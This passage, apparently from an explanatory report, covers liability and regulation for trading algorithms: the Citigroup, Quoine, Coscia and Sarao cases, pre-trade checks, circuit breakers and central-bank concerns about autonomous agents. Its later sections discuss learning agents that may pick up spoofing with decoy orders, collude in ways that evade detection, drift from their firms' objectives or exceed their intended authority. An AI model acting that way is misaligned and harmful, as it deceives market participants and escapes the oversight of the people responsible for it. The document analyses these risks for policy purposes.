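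The SEC called the violation "willful", which in US securities law means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The SEC based its case on the missing controls, and it didn't matter that nobody had wanted the trades.

### Citigroup: $58 million becomes $444 billion

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars.

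A missing data feed helped hide the mistake. One field should have multiplied the number of units by the index price, but with no price available it used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. The system then produced 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time. The trader didn't scroll down before overriding the warnings that could be overridden.

| Stage | Amount |
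|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits the trader couldn't override | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after selling began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

The execution algorithm was a VWAP program that would have spread the sale over the rest of the day. It worked as designed, and its slow pace limited the damage. It sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in about 14 minutes, but even that was 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

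A hard limit on the total value of an order would have stopped the whole sale. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but its London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic began in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. The desk monitoring the program that morning was covering for absent colleagues and didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders. As prices fell, its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why.

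The trader made the typing error, but the regulators fined the firm. The FCA imposed a penalty of £27.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling, and the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, added £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). Germany's BaFin announced a fine of €13.0 million for the group's European subsidiary in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London, but BaFin held that it remained responsible, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024).

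### Quoine: whose knowledge counts?

Fining a firm for poor controls doesn't determine who keeps the money from a trade at an absurd price. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether 13 cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate were valid.

Quoine ran an exchange and was by far its largest market maker. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program, which stopped placing new orders between ether and bitcoin. Six days later the order book was nearly empty. Another Quoine program then calculated that two customers could no longer repay the ether they had borrowed, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

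The best price came from a program run by the trading firm B2C2. The program normally based its quotes on other orders in the book, so its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price for when there were too few. The fallback was 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms, and B2C2 sued.

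Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably. But no person on either side knew that these contracts were being made.

The court therefore looked to the programmer. B2C2's program was deterministic (it always responded to the same input in the same way), so the decision to sell at 10 bitcoin came from the person who wrote that rule. The judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept this price, and had written the rule to take advantage of such a buyer. They also considered what he learned later, because a programmer who discovers such a mistake and leaves the program running shouldn't escape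 responsibility.

Boonen had included the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He hadn't foreseen the chain of failures at Quoine. The court voted four to one to uphold B2C2's claim for breach of contract. The majority added that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. It seemed obvious that such a trader would have seen a malfunction, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance argued that the majority's test required almost prophetic foresight from a programmer. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and said that people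 who trade through them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

Mance's approach gives a fairer result between B2C2 and Quoine, but it could harm other traders. B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would have protected innocent third parties, and nobody argued that the reversal had harmed any here. In a busier market, a firm may hedge a trade within milliseconds and lose money if a court cancels the trade but not the hedge. Clear exchange rules for cancelling extreme trades would avoid much of this problem. Quoine had posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that the notice wasn't part of its contract with B2C2.

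### Coscia and Sarao: intent written into code

Boonen's code helped to clear him, but code can also be used as evidence to convict a trader. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. Cancelling alone is weak evidence of spoofing, because high-frequency traders cancel about 98% of their orders. US prosecutors have to show that the trader already intended to cancel when placing the order.

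*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, describes one of Coscia's trades in copper futures in 2011. His program offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand look strong, and another trader bought the five contracts. The program then did the reverse, placing large sell orders for 184 contracts and buying five contracts back at a lower price. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia ran tens of thousands of such cycles in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

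The best evidence of Coscia's intent was the program's design. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a short time, usually milliseconds, or when one of them began to trade or the small orders were complete. It had no similar rules to stop the small orders from trading.

The trading records matched the design. On the Chicago exchange, 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08% of the large ones. Fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

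Coscia replied that his orders were real, since anyone could trade with them and some people did. When investigators asked why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." A market maker might also cancel the rest of a large order after part of it trades, for fear that the buyer is better informed, so a rule that does this wouldn't prove spoofing on its own. But the Seventh Circuit considered all the evidence and upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence. It distinguished a lawful order, which the trader cancels only if something happens later, from one that the trader never wants filled.

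Navinder Sarao traded stock index futures from his home near London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of using a "layering algorithm" and other methods to create artificial prices on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. In its indictment, the Department of Justice (2015) said that he placed several large orders at different prices to give a false appearance of supply, and that his program made it very unlikely that they would trade by accident. As in Coscia's case, that feature was evidence of intent, because a person who wants to sell has no reason to prevent the sale.

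According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count each of wire fraud and spoofing, so no jury tested this argument against him. He admitted using an automated program between 2009 and 2014. It is harder to convict someone for building a tool than for ordering it and using it to deceive people. Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

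### When nobody chose the strategy

Suppose a firm trains a market-making agent to maximise profit, and the agent learns that its large orders on one side of the book help its small orders on the other side to trade. Nobody at the firm asked for decoy orders or wrote a rule to cancel them. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), by Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas, models when a market-making algorithm would learn to manipulate the order book, and finds that conditions on Nasdaq were suitable for this.

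Much of the evidence against Coscia would be missing in such a case. Prosecutors could still compare how often large and small orders traded, but this would show only what the agent did. For evidence of intent, they would have to look at the decisions people made, such as what to reward, which actions to permit and how to test the agent. A reward that penalised the agent whenever a large order traded would be almost as incriminating as Coscia's cancellation rules, but a reward for profit alone would not be.

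People can also learn about the strategy after the agent starts trading. If a manager sees that the agent fills 36% of its small orders and 0.08% of its large ones, understands why, and leaves it running, that begins to look like intent. The Singapore Court of Appeal took a similar view of knowledge that a programmer gains after writing the code. It also treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. But failing to check is usually only carelessness, so a test based on knowledge can favour a firm that never examines its agent's orders.

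The majority's reasoning in Quoine doesn't fit learning agents well. The judges relied on the program being deterministic, but a trained neural network can be deterministic too, if it stops learning and always gives the same response to the same data. Whether anybody could have known what that response would be matters more. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for AI that "could be said to have a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to apply to them, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would make of the trade rather than on what the programmer thought.

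### Proposals for closing the gap

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed requiring less proof of intent as programs become harder to understand. The usual tests would apply if people supervised a program and could explain its decisions. If the program was opaque and ran without supervision, carelessness in deploying it could be enough for liability.

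This would give firms a good reason to supervise their agents, but courts would have to judge how transparent a neural network is. It would also be risky in criminal law. The Seventh Circuit rejected Coscia's argument that the spoofing law was too vague, partly because the law requires intent. Without that requirement, prosecutors would have much more freedom to choose whom to charge among the many firms that cancel nearly all their orders.

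Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. A court could ask whether a careful firm would have let an agent trade as it did, even if nobody knew the agent would trade that way. Deciding what a careful firm would do is difficult when strategies are secret and change often. A standard based on common practice could also excuse a harmful practice that every firm has adopted.

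Strict liability would make a firm pay for the harm its agent causes, even if the firm had been careful. This avoids questions about anyone's state of mind, but the harm is often hard to measure. Knight's trades, for example, gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. A small firm might be unable to pay, and a large one might stop quoting in volatile markets, when other traders most need its quotes. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the law professor Yesha Yadav argued that strict liability, negligence and intent all fit algorithmic markets poorly.

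Some people have suggested making the program itself legally responsible. This would help victims only if the program had money or insurance, and a firm could use the arrangement to shield its own assets.

EU law already avoids part of the problem, because regulators can treat orders as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, misleading signals, without proving intent. Criminal penalties for serious manipulation still generally require intent. That division seems sensible for learned strategies too, because a firm can pay a fine and retrain its agent, but it would be unfair to imprison somebody for a strategy that nobody chose or knew about. The same approach wouldn't solve the problem of learned collusion, since competition law usually looks for an agreement.

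### Cases since 2025

No public case from 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled who is liable for a manipulative strategy that a program learned by itself. In January 2025 the fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to the SEC over weaknesses in its investment models. Its employees had recognised the weaknesses by 2019, but the firm didn't address them until 2023. Meanwhile, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds that were harmed. As with Knight, the SEC could focus on the firm's controls and didn't have to explain the reasoning behind each trade.

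In July 2025 India's markets regulator provisionally ordered the trading firm Jane Street to give up about $570 million. It alleged that the firm had bought bank shares and futures to push up an index while making larger bets that the index would fall. Jane Street said the trades were ordinary arbitrage. A firm can defend such trades by explaining why it made them, but that would be much harder if an agent had learned the strategy and nobody understood it.

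A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, and the law leaves open how much a user should have foreseen.

This matters for ordinary investors who let a language model trade for them. A customer who tells an agent to "make as much money as you can" doesn't intend to spoof, and probably couldn't recognise spoofing in a list of orders. The customer would normally still have to pay for the agent's trades. But a US broker can't leave all the checking of an agent's orders to the customer, because the rule that Knight broke also covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's market access.

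## How are trading algorithms regulated, and do the rules work?

Regulators mostly try to limit the damage a trading program can do rather than control its strategy. Firms have to check orders before sending them, exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast, and some countries license traders or limit how many messages they send. The case is strongest for pre-trade checks, though much of it comes from disasters at firms that lacked them. Pauses prevent absurd prices but can also speed up a fall, and limits on messages have sometimes made trading more expensive.

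### Checks before an order leaves the firm

By 2009 many US brokers let high-speed trading customers send orders to exchanges in the broker's name without checking the orders first, a practice known as "naked access". The consultancy Aite Group estimated that it accounted for 38% of trading volume in US shares. The broker still had to pay for whatever the customer bought, so a fault in a customer's program could have bankrupted the broker within minutes.

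The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), usually called the Market Access Rule, requires brokers to set a total credit or capital limit for each customer and reject orders that would exceed it. Brokers must also reject orders whose price or size is clearly wrong. According to *Market Access*, guidance from the US broker supervisor FINRA, these checks must take place before the trade, which effectively bans naked access. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

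Suppose a broker lets a customer trade $5 million of shares a day and rejects any single order above $50,000. If a faulty program keeps sending $20,000 orders, each one will pass the size check, but the daily limit will stop the program after 250 orders.

The checks also made trading cheaper. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied US markets around November 2011, when the last part of the rule took effect. The new checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Market makers could then update their quotes more easily, lost less to adverse selection, and passed the entire saving on to other traders. This fits the finding that trading became cheaper when rain interrupted the microwave links to Chicago. The study isn't evidence that the checks prevented mistakes, which was the rule's purpose.

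Knight Capital lost more than $460 million nine months later because it hadn't built the controls that the rule required. In *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, the lawyers Bashur and Eckert (2021) complained that firms had to work out what the rule meant from scattered informal guidance. They put total fines over its first decade at about $80 million. Knight's loss was almost six times that, so fear of a similar loss is probably a better reason to install good controls than fear of a fine.

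The EU's rules are more detailed. Article 17 of MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems, suitable limits and properly tested programs. A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out what this means in practice:

| Area | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and cap the number of messages |
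| Testing | Test a program before its first use and before any substantial update |
| Capacity | Check that its systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the past six months |
| Monitoring | Watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on every venue at once |

If an alert takes five seconds, a program that sends an order every millisecond will have sent 5,000 by then, so automatic limits matter more than alerts. The kill function also can't undo completed trades. If a firm stops an arbitrage program after it has bought the shares but before it has sold the future, the firm still owns the shares and can lose money on them.

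The overall effectiveness of pre-trade checks is hard to judge because orders that firms block never appear in market data. The public learns only about failures, such as Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022, which the bank's limits partly blocked. Regulators could ask firms to report the large orders that their limits blocked and how many of these were mistakes. A limit is useful if it blocks ten real errors a year, but staff will soon learn to override it if it blocks 10,000 sensible orders.

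### The plan to inspect source code

In November 2015 the US futures regulator, the CFTC, tried to go further by proposing Regulation AT. The rule would have required more algorithmic traders to register and to keep their source code available for inspection. CFTC and Department of Justice staff could have demanded the code without a subpoena, a legal order that a firm can challenge in court.

Trading firms objected strongly, since a leak could make a strategy worthless. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that the government shouldn't be able to take such valuable property without a subpoena. A 2016 revision required the commissioners to approve each request, but this didn't satisfy the critics. The CFTC dropped the proposal in 2020.

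The CFTC replaced Regulation AT with three short principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply its own risk controls to every electronic order, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Each exchange decides which controls are suitable, which makes the principles easy to adapt to new technology. It also makes them hard to enforce, because a regulator has to argue about whether an exchange's controls were reasonable.

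Losing the power to inspect code probably didn't make markets much less safe. Prosecutors used the design of Coscia's program against him without that power. To catch the problem in Knight's code in 2012, an inspector would have had to notice that a function unused for nine years could still start, and foresee that one of eight servers would miss an update.

### Pausing a single share

On 6 May 2010 some US shares traded at a cent because the order book had no better offers to buy. Within weeks, US exchanges began to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes. But a single mistaken trade far from the market price could trigger a pause, which came too late to prevent that trade.

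Limit Up–Limit Down, which began to replace these pauses in 2013, blocks trades at prices far from recent ones. For most large companies, shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $20, trades can take place only between $19 and $21. If the market stays at one end of the range for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes to let new orders arrive.

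In *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order-book data to study the pauses that US exchanges introduced after May 2010. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market find a new price. Traders also behaved differently just because they knew a pause was possible. But the pauses didn't calm the market, since volatility and spreads increased afterwards.

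A regulator could reasonably accept that trade-off. An investor who pays a wider spread for a few minutes may lose 0.2% on a trade, while one whose stop-loss order executes at a cent loses almost everything. The costs matter more if pauses are frequent or if many related shares pause at different times.

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. To keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds, a trading program must be able to value those shares and trade them. With some of the shares paused, many of these programs could do neither, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The exchanges later changed how they reopen paused shares.

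### Stopping the whole market

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, except late in the day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

China introduced its own circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% soon after lunch, and the fall reached 7% within about six minutes of trading resuming. On Thursday the index fell 5% in 12 minutes, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after the market reopened. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four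 trading days.

A circuit breaker can speed up a fall because traders rush to sell before the market closes, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund would normally save 1% of the price by spreading a sale over the afternoon. If there is a 50% chance that the market will close first, and being stuck overnight would cost 3%, waiting costs 1.5% on average, more than the 1% it saves. The fund therefore sells at once, which makes the closure more likely and gives other funds the same reason to hurry.

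*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and three co-authors, found this effect in a theoretical model, in which the possibility of a halt raised volatility and made the market more likely to reach the threshold. China's design made the problem worse, because after the first pause the index had to fall only another two percentage points for the market to close. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second triggers only another pause.

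Investors in China, however, were also worried about weak economic data, a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The speed of the fall after each reopening is good evidence that traders were racing to get out, but it doesn't show how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market never reached the next threshold, a 13% fall. The S&P 500 ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had worked as intended and helped calm the market. Four halts in ten days are little evidence, especially when the people who designed the rule are judging it. But these cases show that a market-wide halt needn't cause a panic if the next threshold is far enough away.

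### Licences, labels and limits on messages

Germany was the first large European country with a law specifically on high-frequency trading. From May 2013, firms needed a licence from BaFin even if they traded only their own money, and had to label orders that an algorithm generated. Exchanges had to limit the number of orders a firm sent for each completed trade. MiFID II later introduced similar duties across the EU.

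A firm that sends 1,000 orders and completes 20 trades has an order-to-trade ratio of 50 to 1. A limit on the ratio reduces the load on exchanges' computers and makes some kinds of spoofing harder. But market makers also need to cancel orders when prices change, and they may respond to a limit by quoting less.

The effects of fees on high order-to-trade ratios seem to depend on their design. Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne (2015) found that liquidity worsened after the Milan exchange introduced such a fee in 2012. Canada's charge on messages that year also widened spreads. Oslo's exchange introduced a fee in 2012 too, but Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard (2018) found that liquidity there hardly changed. Oslo charged only above 70 orders per trade and didn't count orders that stayed in the book for more than a second. A market maker could therefore keep quoting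 normally, while a program that sent and cancelled orders within milliseconds had to pay.

In China, anyone who trades shares through a program must first report their accounts, funding, strategies and software. The exchanges treat an account as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day, and can charge it higher fees. The national rules took effect in October 2024 and the exchanges' detailed versions in July 2025. Regulators had become more worried about program trading after quantitative funds suffered heavy losses in early 2024. That February, exchanges barred the fund manager Lingjun from trading for three days because it had sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares (about $360 million) within a minute.

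China's securities regulator said the number of high-frequency accounts fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2024, to about 1,600. The rules discourage high-frequency trading, but the drop in accounts doesn't show whether trading became cheaper or markets became more stable.

India was more concerned about small investors, who were buying programs from unregulated sellers that promised high returns. Its rules have applied to all brokers since April 2026. Sellers must register with an exchange, every order from an algorithm must carry an identifying tag, and brokers are responsible for handling complaints. People who write their own programs don't have to register them if they send no more than ten orders a second.

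India also requires anyone who sells a "black box", a program whose user can't see how it decides, to register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the strategy, and register it again if the logic changes. This gives small investors some protection against a secret strategy that has never worked, but it works only if somebody can describe the logic and tell when it has changed.

### Rules for code that keeps changing

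Limits on orders work equally well for learning agents. A broker's $5 million limit stops an agent after $5 million of trades whether a person wrote the strategy or a neural network learned it, and nobody has to understand why the agent placed its orders.

Testing rules are harder to apply to agents that keep learning. The EU standard requires new tests before a "substantial update", which is easy to recognise when a programmer installs a new version. But suppose an agent retrains every night, and each retraining changes what it would do in a random 1% of situations. No single change looks substantial, yet after 100 nights the agent has changed its behaviour at least once in about 63% of situations, so the original test results may be worthless. ESMA has warned supervisors about this kind of gradual change.

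A firm can avoid untested changes to a live agent by training a copy separately and letting the copy trade only after new tests. The live agent then can't adapt to a crisis as it happens, but supervisors should worry about untested changes during a crisis. For language models, the tests also need to cover the agent's instructions, its tools and the news it reads, because any of these can change its orders while the model stays the same.

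Inspecting source code would help even less now than in 2015, because a neural network's strategy isn't in its code. Replayable records of what the agent saw and did would be more useful.

Most rules apply to each firm separately, and this is their largest gap. Suppose 200 firms each limit their agents to $50 million of sales an hour, and all the agents respond to the same false report by selling. Together they could sell $10 billion in an hour without any firm exceeding its limit. That is more than twice the size of the futures order that helped set off the 2010 crash.

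### The Bank of England changes its tone

Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden suggested in a 2024 speech, *Engaging with the machine*, that stress tests might one day need to examine how firms' models interact, but she didn't think the Bank yet needed to change its technology-neutral rules for individual firms. By June 2026 she was less confident. In *Agents of change*, she told other central bankers that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people couldn't realistically approve everything an agent does (Breeden, 2026). Reuters described this as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient (Seers, 2026).

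Breeden's criticism fits payments better than trading. The rules on algorithmic trading never relied on a person approving each order, because regulators wrote them to deal with trading that lacked such approval. Her concern that many agents could together amplify a fall in prices by responding similarly to the same trigger is more convincing, especially if their objectives have drifted from what their firms intended.

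The Bank is studying this with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's central bank in Project Logos, which places language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In October the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). It had already rejected an accusation from members of Parliament that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

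Breeden also raised the possibility of building public aims into the agents' objectives. A firm could penalise its agent during training for selling heavily in a market with few buyers. But if only one firm does this, its agent will still be holding shares after other firms' agents have sold. Firms would have little reason to adopt such a penalty unless their competitors had to do the same.

In 2024 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), warned that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be responsible for the results (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In November 2026 he again warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The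 evidence for collusion still comes mainly from simulations. The threat to liquidity is easier to believe, since human-written programs have withdrawn from falling markets before.

Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gave the FPC's own assessment. It noted that agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups. But the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wants safeguards to grow along with the authority that firms give their agents.

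An October survey by the Bank and the FCA supports the view that this authority is still modest. Of the financial firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so those for trading could be quite different.

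### The case for keeping the rules we have

The best argument for relying on existing rules is that they already apply to AI. A firm can't avoid an order limit by replacing its program with a neural network, and it remains responsible for the trades. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee took a similar position in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, saying that firms' own risk management and ordinary supervision could help control the risks of AI, including AI agents.

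Special rules for AI would also need a definition of AI. Many execution algorithms use statistical models to predict trading volume, and there is no obvious point at which such a model becomes an agent. Firms could easily avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would cover programs that have run safely for twenty years. The order-to-trade fees show that rules aimed at bad behaviour can also discourage useful trading.

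US regulators have mostly accepted this argument. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that their existing duties apply whatever technology they use. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. FINRA warned brokers in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without a person checking them or go beyond their intended authority, but the report created no new duties.

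The EU also relies mainly on its existing rules for trading. Its AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, but trading isn't on the list. The advisory scientific committee of the EU's systemic risk board has proposed stronger circuit breakers and changes to the rules on insider trading and market abuse (ESRB, 2025).

Existing rules seem adequate for the mistakes of a single agent, provided that supervisors require new tests when it changes. They are weaker against many agents making the same mistake, because no firm can see what its competitors' agents are about to do. A regulator could learn more about how the agents would behave together by running the same simulated shock through many firms' agents and adding up their orders.

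### Could regulators halt faulty AI?

Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would let authorities restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI sends prices out of control. This was a question for research, and the Bank hasn't published a design.

An ordinary circuit breaker can stop trading without anyone knowing why prices are falling. A halt for faulty AI would require somebody to decide within minutes that AI was the cause, but five US agencies found no single cause for the 2014 jump in Treasury prices after months of work. If the remedy is to stop all trading anyway, a price threshold is simpler and faster.

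Stopping only the AI agents would require reliable labels on their orders, like India's tags, and could easily widen the gap between selling and buying. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 futures contracts and buy 600, a gap of 400. If agents account for 70% of the selling and 60% of the buying, removing them leaves 300 contracts to sell and 240 to buy, and the gap shrinks to 60. But if they account for 30% of the selling and 60% of the buying, 700 contracts are left to sell and 240 to buy, and the gap grows to 460.

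A regulator would therefore need to know which side the agents were on before switching them off. It would also need other countries to cooperate, because currencies and futures trade around the world. When sterling fell in 2016, a trading pause in Chicago seems to have made trading elsewhere worse. A power to stop only the agents that use a model with a confirmed fault would be less disruptive, but exchanges would need to know which model was behind each order, not just that an algorithm placed it.
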